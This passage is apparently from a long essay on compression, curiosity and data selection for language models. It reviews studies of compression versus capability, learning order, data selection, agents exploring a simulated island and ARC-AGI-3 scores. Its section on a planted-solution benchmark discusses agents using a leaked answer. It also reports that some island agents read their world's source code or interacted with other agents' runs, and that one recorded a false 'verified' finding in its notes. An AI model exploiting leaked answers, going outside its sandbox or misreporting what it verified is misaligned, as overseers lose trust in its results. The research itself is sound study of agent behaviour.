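The idea of using compression to measure intelligence is older than large language models. *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch* (2026) traces it back through a 1999 proposal to use text compression as an intelligence test and the Hutter Prize of 2006, a contest to compress Wikipedia.

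In 2023 Delétang and colleagues tested how well language models compress data other than text. They took a gigabyte each of Wikipedia, greyscale image patches and recorded speech, cut them into 2,048-byte pieces, and encoded each piece separately. The largest model was Chinchilla 70B, a Google DeepMind model with 70 billion weights, trained mainly on text. For comparison they used standard file compressors, which they ran on whole files, and small networks they trained on 100 megabytes of Wikipedia. The table gives the compressed size as a percentage of the original, ignoring the size of the model.

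| Compressor | Images | Speech | Wikipedia | Random data |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Chinchilla 70B | 48.0 | 21.0 | 8.3 | 100.8 |
| Small network trained on Wikipedia | 215.8 | 228.2 | 17.0 | 224.0 |
| PNG (for images) | 58.5 | 32.2 | 42.9 | 100.0 |
| FLAC (for audio) | 61.9 | 30.9 | 89.5 | 107.8 |
| LZMA2 | 57.9 | 29.9 | 23.0 | 100.0 |
| gzip | 70.7 | 36.4 | 32.3 | 100.0 |

The paper's abstract gives Chinchilla even lower figures, 43.4% for images and 16.4% for speech. By either set of figures, a model trained on text compressed images and speech better than formats designed for them. The text result is less impressive, since Chinchilla's training data included Wikipedia.

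Chinchilla's weights stayed fixed throughout, so it could adapt to images or speech only through in-context learning within each 2,048-byte piece of input. Its compression did improve as it processed more of each piece. The small network, by contrast, more than doubled the size of the images. This suggests that Chinchilla could compress images and speech because it was larger or because its training text was more varied, but the two networks differ in both, so the comparison can't separate the two explanations.

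At two bytes per weight, Chinchilla takes up 140 gigabytes, so if we count the weights, the "compressed" gigabyte of Wikipedia is about 140 times its original size. Prequential coding would remove the need to include the weights, but both sender and receiver would have to train Chinchilla from scratch.

In *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested whether models that compress better are also more capable. They measured how many bits per character 31 public models, including the Llama 2 and Mistral families, needed for recent web pages, Python code and mathematics papers. They compared the results with the models' scores on 12 benchmarks of knowledge, coding and mathematics. Across models of different sizes and designs, the average score rose almost in a straight line as the number of bits fell. The correlation was −0.93 overall and about −0.95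 within each area, and a model's score was typically about 3 percentage points off the line.

The correlation between compression and benchmark scores is strong, but it doesn't show that compression causes capability. Bigger models trained on more data tend to compress better and score higher. Huang and colleagues left three Qwen models out of the mathematics fit because those models appeared to have been trained on benchmark questions. They tested only base models, which have been pretrained but not tuned further.

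Xuyang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Is Compression Really Linear with Code Intelligence?*, repeated the coding comparison with newer models and found no clear linear relation. They then briefly trained every model to format its answers properly and tested them on a broader set of coding tasks. Bits per character had a correlation of −0.956 with the logarithm of the score. They think the linear relation found earlier was one end of this curve. Better compression still went with better coding, which is the finding that matters here, but Huang and colleagues were premature in calling the linear relation "a universal principle".

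Their most useful result for the question of curiosity is that the correlation was much weaker when they compared mathematics scores with compression of general web pages, or knowledge scores with compression of code. A model's skill depends on what it compresses well, and somebody has to choose what that will be.

### Whether past progress predicts future progress

A progress seeker finds out how much it gained from a source only after learning from it, a difficulty that isn't apparent in the three-source example. To choose its next source, it has to forecast its progress, and the obvious forecast is that it will keep improving on the sources where it has been improving.

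Herrmann and Schmidhuber (2026), in *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress*, ask when that forecast is justified. They start from Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a given string. Finding short programs takes computation, so they consider the shortest program that produces the string within a limited number of steps. As the limit rises, the length of this program falls in sudden drops, each of which corresponds to a discovery. The string combines what the learner already knows with the new object, so the measure reflects whether the object is interesting to that learner.

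Suppose the search has allowed models of up to $t$ bits, and the last drop came at $m$ bits. The chance of another drop is then roughly

$$P(\text{another drop}) \approx 2^{-(t-m)}$$

apart from a correction factor that depends on the length of the string. Every extra bit of model complexity that passes without a discovery about halves the chance of another one. The size and number of the earlier drops hardly matter. That is a surprise, because many curious systems go by the size of recent progress, including the robots of Oudeyer and colleagues.

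The forecast depends on what kind of world produced the string. Herrmann and Schmidhuber compare three possibilities, which they picture as different ways for a monkey to type at random:

- If the monkey types the string itself, the formula holds, but even when another drop comes it saves only about two bits.
- If the monkey types a program that outputs the string, the formula still holds and the expected savings are much larger. Structure is more common in such a world.
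- If the monkey must also specify a time limit for the program, the expected future progress is practically zero, because programs that take very long to run are so improbable.

These proofs concern running times that no physical computer could reach. Herrmann and Schmidhuber therefore ran every program up to a certain length in three simple computing systems, for as many as 100,000 steps each. The largest set contained about 2.3 billion programs in Brainfuck, a deliberately minimal programming language. In all three systems, the average remaining progress shrank as the time since the last drop grew, so recent progress predicted somewhat more to come even when running time was limited.

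This is fair evidence that the forecast can work, since the three systems have little in common, but it isn't evidence about language models or robots. Herrmann and Schmidhuber argue that neural network training should follow a similar course of plateaus and drops, but they didn't test this. They also suspect that recency is too simple a rule for things with structure at many levels, such as weather or living organisms, and that a long record of discoveries should count for more in those cases.

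### Does compression make curiosity unnecessary?

The work on compression suggests an argument that a machine can become intelligent without a curiosity reward, because compression yields intelligence and ordinary training already compresses.

Compression leads to broad skill only when the data contains a broad range of learnable structure, so the premise is too strong as it stands. A model that assigns each side of a coin a probability of 1/2 compresses coin flips as well as possible, but it has no significant skill. *Why We Care About Understanding* (2026), a philosophical paper, considers a similar objection, that a program can make a .zip file without understanding the text. It replies that even a .zip program is sensitive to some structure in the text, but that compression alone doesn't settle what the compressor has understood.

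The argument also leaves out how the data is chosen. In the three-source example, the passive learner did well because its mixture included the pattern, but it could not have picked that mixture by minimising its own loss. So compression covers the learning, but it can't fully replace curiosity because something else has to find the informative data. That could be a person who assembles a good corpus, in which case the machine needs no curiosity reward. The conclusion may therefore be true of language models, even though the argument doesn't establish it.

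Schmidhuber argued in 2008 that real agents, which have limited computation and few external rewards, should have curiosity built in because it saves time. He didn't claim it was necessary, since an ideal learner with unlimited computing time would discover for itself whether curiosity was useful. Language models trained on a ready-made corpus are consistent with this argument, and they show that a machine can also save time by learning from what others have already found.

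There is a better objection to curiosity, which is that past progress need not predict future progress. Add a fourth source to the example, one that costs 1 bit per symbol for its first 10,000 symbols and nothing after that. Until the drop it looks exactly like the coin, so a progress seeker will abandon it. The passive learner doesn't forecast anything, and on an equal mixture of four sources it reaches the drop after 40,000 symbols. Schmidhuber gives a real case of structure that looks like noise. The digits of π seem random to any simple statistical learner, although a very short program generates all of them. (Passive training wouldn't help much there either, since the learner would have to find the program.)

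In the worlds Herrmann and Schmidhuber studied, late breakthroughs are rare, so abandoning a source after a long stagnation is usually a good choice. Where late breakthroughs are common, a fixed mixture is safer, provided that reading takes so little time and computing power that most of it can be wasted. An agent with a body often can't waste that much, because it has to move and wait to get each observation. Researchers still propose curiosity for such agents. *Artificial Agency Program* (2026) rewards an agent with limited sensors and computing power for improved compression, and weighs that reward against the resources used in acting.

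## Language models trained to predict a fixed body of text

During pretraining, a language model is a passive learner, like the one in the three-source example. Yet language models have acquired a much broader range of skills than any agent trained on curiosity alone.

### One objective, many skills

A program splits the text into tokens. At each position, the model reads the tokens so far and outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The program computes the loss on the token that actually came next, calculates how a small change to each weight would alter that loss, and adjusts all the weights slightly to lower it. A document of 1,000 tokens yields about 1,000 predictions, with the correct answers taken from the text itself.

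An untrained model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens starts with a loss of about 15.6 bits per token, because it treats every token as roughly equally likely. Learning which words are common lowers the loss by several bits, but lowering it further takes more varied skills. Predicting the verb after "The keys to the cabinet" takes grammar, and finishing "The capital of Peru is" takes a fact. If Anna hides a letter in a drawer and Ben moves it while she is out, predicting where she will look takes some model of what Anna believes.

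*The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of predicting what follows "2534 + 7261 = ". There are 81 million pairs of four-digit numbers, so a model needs far less capacity to learn a procedure for addition than to memorize every sum.

Although this argument shows that very good prediction requires many skills, training might not produce them, because learning a rare skill barely lowers the average loss. If one token in a million depends on addition, and knowing how to add saves ten bits on that token, the average loss falls by only 0.00001 bits per token. Experiments were therefore needed to find out whether ordinary training would produce such skills.

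OpenAI's GPT-3 provided much of the early evidence. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) described it in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*. They trained it to predict text, and it had 175 billion weights, ten times as many as any earlier model of its kind. They gave it new tasks only as text, often with a few worked examples, and left its weights unchanged. It sometimes came close to systems tuned for a particular task, and human evaluators had difficulty telling its news articles from real ones. It did poorly on some tests, and a few results were hard to interpret because it had been trained on so much of the web.

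Today's models can write and debug software, use tools and work through long mathematical arguments, but prediction isn't the only source of these abilities. After pretraining, developers tune a model on examples of good answers and then apply reinforcement learning. The reward may come from human preferences or from a verifier, such as tests that a program must pass.

It is hard to divide the credit for a language model's abilities exactly between pretraining and reinforcement learning. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) judged in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* that the vast majority of learning took place in pretraining, but developers have since relied much more on reinforcement learning. Roughly, pretraining supplies the knowledge and component skills, and reinforcement learning makes the model better at following instructions and combining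 many steps without going wrong. Reinforcement learning depends on pretraining because it can only reinforce good answers that the model already produces at least occasionally.

Rewards for preferred or correct answers are extrinsic, so this later training doesn't need a curiosity reward either. GPT-3 is already strong evidence against the claim that broad skill requires one. The weaker claim, that something must serve curiosity's three functions, needs further examination.

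### Breadth comes from the corpus

Michaud and colleagues offer a simple model of how the contents of a corpus turn into skills. They assume that what a network learns comes in separate pieces, called quanta, such as a fact or a procedure. Each is either learned or not. If we rank the quanta by how often they help with a prediction, the $k$-th helps on a fraction of examples

$$p_k \propto k^{-(\alpha+1)}$$

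where $\alpha$ sets how quickly usefulness falls off. If a network has learned the first $n$ quanta, its remaining avoidable loss comes from all the later ones, and their frequencies add up to roughly $n^{-\alpha}$. The loss therefore follows a power law, as researchers observe in real models.

Suppose the network needs $\tau$ relevant examples to learn any one quantum. In a corpus of $D$ examples, it will learn the quanta for which $Dp_k$ is at least $\tau$. A skill that takes 1,000 examples to learn and comes up once in ten million needs a corpus of ten billion. The learner in this model never searches for informative data, so the corpus has to be large enough that even rare skills come up often enough to be learned.

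Michaud and colleagues measured an $\alpha$ of about 0.083 for the Pythia family of public language models. If their model of scaling is right, ten times as much data would let a language model learn about 8.4 times as many quanta but reduce its avoidable loss by only about 16%.

### Order comes partly from training

Michaud and colleagues built an artificial dataset of 500 subtasks to test whether frequency can determine the order of learning. In each subtask, the network had to compute whether a particular set of three bits, out of 100, contained an odd number of ones. The subtasks were equally hard, but some came up much more often than others. The network learned them roughly in order of frequency, even though nobody had sorted the examples. Its error on a single subtask would stay flat for a while and then drop, while its average error over all the subtasks fell smoothly.

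Michaud and colleagues' evidence from real language models is weaker. They took 10,000 predictions from the smallest Pythia model and grouped them by which weights training on each one would change. Many groups could be interpreted as skills, such as continuing a numbered sequence. Group sizes fell off with an exponent of about −1.24, compared with the predicted −1.08, but the uncertainty was at least 0.2. Predictions of most tokens also improved gradually as models grew, whereas the simplest form of the theory has sudden jumps. The researchers say their riskiest assumption is probably that everything comes in discrete pieces. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) adds that the theory usually underestimates how quickly loss falls with further training steps.

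Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) provide more direct evidence on learning order in *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*. They tested saved copies of several public models from different stages of pretraining on 91 small tasks. Some tasks were simple, such as turning "run" into "running", and others chained simple tasks together, such as turning "run" into "RUNNING". They counted a task as learned when a model's accuracy first passed a fixed threshold.

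The models learned to copy text first, then to do simple string operations and find facts in a passage, then logic and simple world knowledge, and finally multi-step arithmetic. The order was similar across models, with an average rank correlation of 0.81 across 45 pairs of models. The correlation between Amber and Crystal was 0.87, even though one was trained mostly on ordinary language and the other heavily on code. In 54 of 76 cases, the models learned a combined task no earlier than either of its parts.

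That leaves 22 exceptions, though the combination came before both parts in only three of them. The similarity between models dropped substantially when Liu and colleagues measured each model against its own best score instead of a fixed threshold. They argue that the fixed threshold is the better measure, because a weak model can get close to its own best score and still be bad at the task. I find that reasonable for judging when a skill becomes usable, but it means the result applies to one definition of learning.

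Language models normally train on text in shuffled order, so they evidently don't need it sorted by difficulty. The robot rewarded only for moving a ball needed an easy start because it could learn nothing from its early failures. A language model gets a graded loss on every token, so it can still learn easy things from difficult text. For example, it can learn spelling and grammar from a page of advanced physics long before it can learn the physics. It has to read more text as a result, because it sees the hard parts of the page before it can learn from them.

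The third job of a curiosity drive is to supply new problems, and the prediction objective doesn't do this. If developers want the model to learn something the corpus doesn't contain, they have to add it.

### What a learner gains by choosing

A standard example from active learning shows how many fewer labeled points a learner can need when it chooses them itself. Suppose a number line from 0 to 1 has a hidden boundary, with all points below it blue and all points above it red. The learner has to locate the boundary to within 0.001.

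A learner that can choose which points to ask about starts with the middle, then asks about the middle of the half that must contain the boundary, and so on. Each answer halves the remaining interval, so ten questions are enough to shrink it by a factor of $2^{10} = 1{,}024$.

If the points arrive at random, the nearest of $n$ points on each side of the boundary is about $1/n$ away on average, so the uncertain interval is about $2/n$ wide. Narrowing it to a thousandth of the line therefore takes around 2,000 points. Once the interval has shrunk to a hundredth of the line, 99 points in 100 fall outside it and add no information. Making the answer ten times more precise takes ten times as many random points, but only three or four more if the learner chooses them.

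The situation is somewhat different for language models, because one passage of text can teach many things at once. If there are 1,000 separate boundaries to learn, and each document contains one random point for every boundary, a passive learner still needs about 2,000 documents. An active learner that can ask about only one boundary at a time needs 10,000 questions. The active learner uses far less information, but passive learning may still be the better choice if existing text is much easier to get than answers to new questions.

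### Cause and correlation

Some questions can't be answered by passive observation alone. Suppose the records of a house show that lamps A and B are always on or off together. B may get its current through A, or a hidden switch may control both. Both arrangements produce identical records, so a longer record doesn't help. Removing the bulb from lamp A while both are lit would distinguish them, because B goes out only if its current runs through A.

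The computer scientist Judea Pearl, who developed much of the modern theory of causation, argued from this that a system that only optimizes some property of observed data remains at the level of association, whatever its objective. On this view, a language model could never learn to reason about actions and experiments.

Lampinen and colleagues reply that a learner can pick up a method of experimenting from passive data and use it later, when it is able to act. The method is to change each variable and see what happens, then use the results to reach a goal. A learner that has seen enough demonstrations can copy the first stage in a new situation. It then has the information it needs, so it can in principle get the second stage right.

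They tested this with a system of five variables, A to E, whose causal links changed in every episode. The agent learned only by imitating an expert that first experimented on every variable and then chose the best action for a given goal. In the training episodes, D never affected E, even indirectly. In the test episodes, the strongest influence on E ran through D. The agent experimented, discovered the new link and earned close to the best possible reward. Its choices matched the expert's better than they matched two simple rules of thumb or two strategies based on correlations.

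A second version had ten variables, and a cue marked the five that mattered. The agent learned to experiment on just those five, including in combinations it had never seen.

Chinchilla, a language model trained only to predict text, had to find out whether colour, shape or texture determined which object was the right one. Its prompt contained four worked examples in which the deciding property was always one of two, and the test used the third. Chinchilla succeeded when the examples included explanations and reasoning, but not without them.

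These experiments partly answer Pearl's objection. Passive training can teach a system how to experiment, and text contains many descriptions of experiments and their results. But the agent learned about the new link from D to E by intervening, which fits Pearl's view that observation wasn't enough. If nobody has done the experiment that would settle a question, a model often can't settle it during pretraining.

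The experiments were also easy in important ways. The systems were small and contained no feedback loops, the expert behaved almost perfectly, and the researchers chose Chinchilla's prompts for good performance on the two properties in the examples. Lampinen and colleagues expect that active training will generally produce more robust causal strategies.

### People choose the data, and sometimes models help

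The model passively receives its training data, which its developers choose with care. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) describes how developers usually extract the text from web pages, clean it, remove duplicates and apply coarse filters. They can then select documents individually or in whole groups. The paper's own method, BETR, selects documents by matching them to training examples from the benchmarks the model should do well on.

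Developers also decide how much of each kind of text to use. *Loss-Guided Pretraining Data Selection for Time-Series Foundation Models* (2026) briefly reviews work on language models, including one method that sets these proportions using a small proxy model and others that adjust them during training.

Other methods let the learner's current state influence which examples it sees. Training on the examples with the highest loss has the same flaw as rewarding prediction error, because mislabelled examples also have a high loss. In *Prioritized Training on Points that are Learnable*, Mindermann, Brauner and colleagues (2022) instead asked which example would most improve predictions on a separate holdout set.

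Trying every example would take far too long, but Bayes' rule gives a shortcut. Let $D$ be the data learned so far, $H$ the holdout set and $z$ a candidate example, with all probabilities referring to labels given their inputs. Then

$$\log\frac{p(H \mid D,z)}{p(H \mid D)} = \log\frac{p(z \mid D,H)}{p(z \mid D)}$$

The candidate helps predict the holdout set exactly as much as the holdout set helps predict the candidate. To make the right-hand side cheap to compute, Mindermann and colleagues train a small reference model on the holdout set alone. Their score, the reducible holdout loss, is

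$$s(z) = L_{\text{learner}}(z) - L_{\text{reference}}(z)$$

where each $L$ is a model's loss on the candidate. At every step the learner scores a large random batch and trains on the highest-scoring tenth.

The score works well on the three sources from the compression example if the reference model has already learned the pattern. The constant source scores $0 - 0 = 0$ and the coin scores $1 - 1 = 0$. The pattern scores $1 - 0.2 = 0.8$ at first, and its score falls to zero as the learner masters it. The score can even identify the source that looks random for 10,000 symbols and then becomes predictable, provided that the reference model has already trained past that point. A progress seeker has no reference model to indicate whether there is more to learn.

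The experiments mostly used image classification. The table gives final accuracy in percent, and "noisy" means the researchers randomly changed 10% of the labels.

| Dataset | Highest loss first | Random order | Reducible holdout loss |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Clothing-1M | 65 | 70 | 72 |
| CIFAR-10 | 90 | 87 | 91 |
| CIFAR-10, noisy | 28 | 85 | 91 |
| CIFAR-100 | 42 | 54 | 61 |
| CIFAR-100, noisy | 4 | 50 | 60 |

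Selecting the examples with the highest loss worked very badly on the noisy datasets, much as seeking prediction error does for an agent facing a noisy television. On Clothing-1M, a set of clothing pictures from the web with many wrong labels, selecting by reducible holdout loss took on average 18 times fewer training steps than random order. It reduced computation by a factor of only 2.7, because the learner must also score many examples that it never trains on.

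Kaddour and colleagues (2023) tested the method on language models in *No Train No Gain*. The gains from selection largely vanished once they counted the computation used to choose each batch, though they did not count the computation used to prepare the reference model.

### Selecting whole batches

Evans, Parthasarathy and colleagues (2024), in *Data curation via joint example selection further accelerates multimodal learning*, extended the idea to models that match images with captions. Such a model has to pick out the right caption from all those in the batch, so the difficulty of an example depends on its neighbours. A caption about a dog is easy to match among pictures of cars and hard among pictures of dogs. They therefore score a whole batch $B$:

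$$s(B) = \ell(B \mid \theta) - \ell(B \mid \theta^*)$$

Here $\ell$ is the average loss on the batch, $\theta$ is the learner's weights, and $\theta^*$ is the reference model's weights. Comparing all possible batches is impractical, so the program builds one in 16 steps. At each step it adds examples that score well together with those it has already picked.

On images and captions, a model trained with this method matched a leading system using up to 13 times fewer training steps. A version that scores images at low resolution needed about ten times less computation, including the computation used for selection.

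However, it relied on a reference model trained on a smaller set that people had strictly filtered for quality. People therefore had to specify what good data looked like before the program could find more of it. A strictly filtered reference set improved results by 2.7%, while a loosely filtered one improved them by 0.3%. The reference model did worse than an ordinarily trained model on six of eight tests, so the large collection still contributed something that the small one lacked.

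### Recent results for language models

Fan and Jaggi (2026), in *DAiSy*, reduce the cost of selection for language models. They define the value of a document as the amount by which one training step on it would lower the loss on a chosen target set. To first order, this is

$$u(x) \approx \eta\,\langle P\nabla L_{\text{target}},\, \nabla \ell(x)\rangle$$

where $\eta$ is the step size, $P$ is the optimizer's rescaling of the gradient, and the two gradients show how the losses on the target set and on document $x$ change with the weights. A document is valuable if learning from it pushes the weights in a direction that also helps on the target.

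Ordinary training computes most of the inputs to this formula, but only for documents that the model trains on. A small linear model, trained on those documents' values, predicts the value of a new document from a precomputed summary of its contents. The procedure adds about 5.6% to the computation.

Fan and Jaggi trained models with 124 million and 720 million weights, using questions from reasoning benchmarks as the target set. With selection, the models reached the same loss on those benchmarks as ordinary training, using 7.6 and 4.7 times fewer tokens respectively. Two earlier selection methods did worse than random order with the same computing time. These models are small by current standards, so it's uncertain how much of the saving would remain at full scale.

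The more selective the program was, however, the worse the models became at predicting ordinary web text. When Fan and Jaggi used a sample of ordinary web text as the target, selection brought no gain.

Selection can also cause overfitting when data is scarce. In one experiment, the models had only ten billion training tokens. Training on them for about 3.4 passes in random order did no noticeable harm. But a selector that gave too much weight to the model's past preferences repeatedly chose the same few documents, and the model overfitted. The best selector updated its preferences faster but retained enough information from earlier to identify relevant documents.

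### Is this curiosity under another name?

Elmoznino and colleagues use "intrinsic curiosity" as another term for automated data selection, and *Prioritizing Samples in Reinforcement Learning with Reducible Loss* (2022) interprets reducible loss as a measure of information gain. Reducible loss resembles learning progress in that it is a difference between two losses and is small for noise and for things the learner already knows.

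A curious agent gains information about how its environment works, whereas the score of Mindermann and colleagues measures information about a holdout set that people choose. When that set is a random sample of the training data, the score comes close to curiosity because it doesn't favor a particular task. When the target is a set of benchmark questions, as in Fan and Jaggi's main experiments, the signal is extrinsic.

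These methods also choose only from data that people have already collected. Elmoznino and colleagues want to train a policy to gather data and reward it for learning progress, which would be a curiosity reward in the full sense. They estimate that progress from a model's in-context learning, so they don't have to retrain the model after each observation. They prove that the estimate converges to the true learning progress in settings such as active learning, where the observations don't form a sequence in time. The survey *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026) likewise argues that a fully autonomous system should select its training data using its own internal state.

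It's not clear that selecting training text would help a language model learn much faster from the text it already has. Fan and Jaggi's experiment with ordinary web text as the target comes closest to testing this, and selection didn't help. On Clothing-1M, by contrast, selection using a holdout set with no special target brought a large gain, probably because so many of the labels were wrong. Language model developers filter out much of the useless text before pretraining, which leaves less to gain from selection.

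## Pretrained agents given no task and no reward

During pretraining, a language model doesn't choose its training data. Once developers connect the pretrained model to tools or a simulated body, its outputs become actions that determine much of what it observes. Such an agent could find informative data for itself, which was the first function of a curiosity drive, even if nothing rewards it for doing so. Whether it does depends a good deal on the model and on whether the agent already has a task.

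### Thirty hours on an island

In *Is this machine playing?*, Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026) gave 13 agents a body on a small simulated island, with no assignment, no score and no way to win. Each agent was a copy of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, running the model Claude Opus 4.7, with text files for long-term memory. It read text descriptions of the island and could walk, jump, and pick up, place or throw objects. The island had platforms of different heights, the tallest called the Spire, as well as twelve cubes, a rock and a ring.

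Each session opened with the word "Begin". Whenever the agent ended its turn, a program told it to keep doing whatever it wanted. Every hour the program cleared the conversation and reset the island, so only the agent's own files carried over.

The agents stacked cubes into towers, climbed platforms, laid out pictures on the ground and improvised versions of basketball and bowling. The Spire is too high to reach by jumping, but eight of the 13 agents got to the top by standing on the rock or a pile of cubes. Some also ran experiments. One agent noticed that a cube thrown during a jump flew unusually high, and guessed that thrown objects inherit the thrower's velocity. It then threw a cube upward while falling, and the cube rose less than one thrown from the ground, consistent with its guess.

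The runs started the same way but diverged. One agent made a picture on the ground in 25 consecutive sessions, each time checking its list of past pictures and choosing a new shape. The agent that had experimented with throwing spent most of its last 15 hours on patterns and constellations. A learning-progress reward would have fallen close to zero well before then, because an agent learns little about how the island works by rearranging the same twelve cubes. In the later hours, the agents seem to have been seeking variety more than information.

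The models came up with the activities, but the program around them also did much to keep them going. In trials without the hourly reset, the agents became less active after a few hours and often fell into idle loops. Even in the final version, some answered the "continue" message with a single dot and did nothing.

### What the starting text contributed

One of the starting files described the agent as "naturally curious", easily bored and fond of exploring. That is close to an instruction to explore, so Cloos and colleagues ran five more agents without the file and with a much shorter system prompt. After 30 hours, the researchers saw no clear difference in the range of activities between these agents and the earlier ones.

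The description of a curious character therefore probably didn't make the agents explore, but the remaining text wasn't neutral. It still included the "continue" message and the memory file templates, which ask the agent to record techniques it has learned and to list hypotheses with what would confirm or refute them. Such headings give a model a strong hint that it should find something to write under them. Five runs is also a small sample, and the comparison relies on whether each agent recorded each activity on a fixed list.

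Other models did much less, even with the full description. The researchers ran five agents on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and five on Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6, each in its own company's coding assistant. Only one GPT-5.5 agent reported building a tower, no Kimi agent reported making a pattern on the ground, and only one of the ten reported reaching the Spire. Opus 4.7 did a wide range of things even without the description, so the difference must come from the models or the coding assistants, which changed together.

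Capability may partly explain the play-like behaviour. A language model scored the first ten hours of each run for such behaviour, and Opus 4.7 accumulated about five times the score of Haiku 4.5, a smaller Anthropic model.

### What the agents learned

Cloos and colleagues then gave the 13 experienced agents four one-hour tasks and compared them with 13 newcomers whose memory files contained only the templates. Both groups used the same model weights, so any advantage had to come from the files.

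The experienced agents placed an average of 10.3 objects on the Spire, compared with 3.5 for the newcomers. When asked to build as many five-block towers as possible, eight experienced agents built more than two, with a maximum of 16. Only two newcomers built more than two, with a maximum of six. More than half of the newcomers failed a task that required throwing a block onto the Spire without climbing any platform, compared with three of the experienced agents. The two groups did about equally well at building the tallest single tower, although two experienced agents did worse than every newcomer.

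To find out which notes mattered, the researchers erased specific knowledge from an agent's files and ran the tasks again. The island starts with enough cubes for two five-block towers, but a hard impact from the rock creates more, a rule the designers had hidden for agents to discover. Erasing every mention of this rule from one agent's files cut its average from six towers to two and left its other scores unchanged. Erasing the mid-jump throw from another agent's files raised its time to land a block on the Spire from 60 seconds to 19 minutes. The designers hadn't known this throw was possible. A coding model had added the rule allowing it when writing the island's program, although the designers' instructions didn't mention it.

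Some of the notes were wrong. One agent had written that placing cubes was unreliable for stacking and that it should throw them instead. It built significantly taller towers after the researchers erased that note. Another agent had measured a lift of about two centimetres from a jump, recorded as "verified" that jumping was useless for climbing, and advised its future self not to waste time on it. That agent never got onto a platform, while all the others recorded a way to climb by jumping.

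A curiosity reward might not have prevented that mistake. An agent that seeks information gain uses its current beliefs to estimate how much it would learn from each action. If it is certain that jumping is useless, it expects to learn nothing from another jump.

These tests are good evidence that the agents found useful information without a reward for finding it. They don't show that the agents learned more from free exploration than they would have from 30 hours of assigned practice, or even 30 hours of random actions, because the tests compared them only with newcomers. The designers had also stocked the island with things worth tinkering with, much as game designers had done for the agents trained on curiosity reward.

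### Ignoring a planted answer

Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, reached a much less favorable conclusion about agents that were given a task. They planted a complete solution in the agent's environment and recorded whether the agent came across it and whether it then used it. Any command that referred to the solution counted as use, so reading it was enough. They were testing what they call environmental curiosity, the ability to recognize and investigate unexpected but relevant observations.

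The tasks came from three benchmarks. Terminal-Bench consists of command-line jobs, and SWE-Bench Verified consists of real software bugs. In both, the solution was planted as a file in the agent's working folder. AppWorld consists of everyday digital chores such as managing email. Its solution was planted as a command whose help text read "returns the complete solution to this task". The first two columns of figures give the range across three models, as a share of all runs. The last column gives the success rate of one of those models, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, without and with the planted solution.

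| Tasks | Found the solution | Used it | gpt-oss-120b's success rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Terminal-Bench | 79–81% | 37–50% | 44.5% → 55.9% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | 53–98% | 6–17% | 45.9% → 46.9% |
| AppWorld | over 90% | under 7% | 40.5% → 43.1% |

"Ignore" is a little strong for Terminal-Bench, where gpt-oss-120b used the file in about 46% of the runs that found it, and a version of Cohere's Command A Reasoning that the researchers had trained on similar tasks used it in about 63%. The word is fair for AppWorld, where gpt-oss-120b saw the help text in 97.5% of runs and called the command in 0.5%.

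It's less clear that curiosity is what's missing. The solution would have helped with the task, so even an agent that cared only about finishing should have looked at it. An agent might also notice a leaked answer and not use it because that would be cheating, and many users would prefer that it didn't. The counts don't distinguish agents that chose not to use the solution from agents that saw it but didn't register it.

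Some of the study's other results suggest that agents left solutions unused out of habit rather than because they objected to cheating. In every configuration tested, giving agents a dedicated file-editing tool made them less likely to use a solution they had found. In a model fine-tuned without that tool, the relative drop ranged from 14% to 48%. An objection to cheating shouldn't depend on which editor is available. Engländer and colleagues suspect that agents with the tool start editing immediately instead of looking around first.

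Raising gpt-oss-120b's reasoning effort from low to high increased how often it used the planted solution on Terminal-Bench from 11% to 37%, but the rate stayed near zero on AppWorld. Telling agents to investigate every file they discovered also helped. The prompt that worked best with planted solutions also worked best on the ordinary version of Terminal-Bench.

Narrow training made agents less inclined to investigate. The researchers fine-tuned one copy of Command A Reasoning on AppWorld's own tasks and another on a broader set of command-line tasks, then tested both on AppWorld with the solutions planted. The narrowly trained copy succeeded more often on a single attempt (44.2% against 34.5%) but called the solution command less often (3.7% against 6.3%). With ten attempts per task, the broadly trained copy solved more tasks at least once (69.0% against 65.8%). The narrowly trained copy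 had learned a more dependable routine and tried fewer alternatives.

All this suggests that the agents were following a learned routine and paid too little attention to anything outside it. That is compatible with the island study, where the agents had no task to attend to. In its early trials, before the researchers isolated each agent, some agents read the source code of their world or came across other agents' runs and began to interact with them. The two studies also used different models, and the island results varied greatly between models.

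### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of simple video games in which the player isn't told the goal (ARC Prize Foundation, *ARC-AGI-3*, 2026). The player sees a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells and can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell. It has to work out what these actions do and what the goal is. Each game has at least six levels that build on one another. The designers excluded words, numbers and recognisable pictures, and tried to avoid any resemblance to existing games. Untrained people have solved every game.

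The score measures how few actions the player needs. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* gives the formula used at launch for each completed level:

$$\text{level score} = \left(\frac{\text{human actions}}{\text{agent actions}}\right)^2$$

The human figure is the number of actions taken by the second-best of ten first-time players. An agent that takes ten times as many actions scores 1%. An unfinished level scores zero, and later levels count for more. The agent can reason for any length of time between actions. At launch, the score for a level was capped at 100%, but *VISTA* (2026) describes a later version of the rule that allows up to 115% for beating the human figure.

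An agent could finish every level and still score 62.7% if it always took about 26% more actions than the human, so the score is not the share of games solved.

In March 2026, ARC Prize's first results put the best model at 0.37%, and an April revision raised the best score to 0.50%. Scores then rose quickly:

| Date in 2026 | Model | Score |
|---|---|---:|
| March | Best model at release | 0.50% |
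| July | OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| July | Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% |
| September | OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, Standard harness | 62.7% |
| September | OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, Provider Adapter harness | 99.9% |

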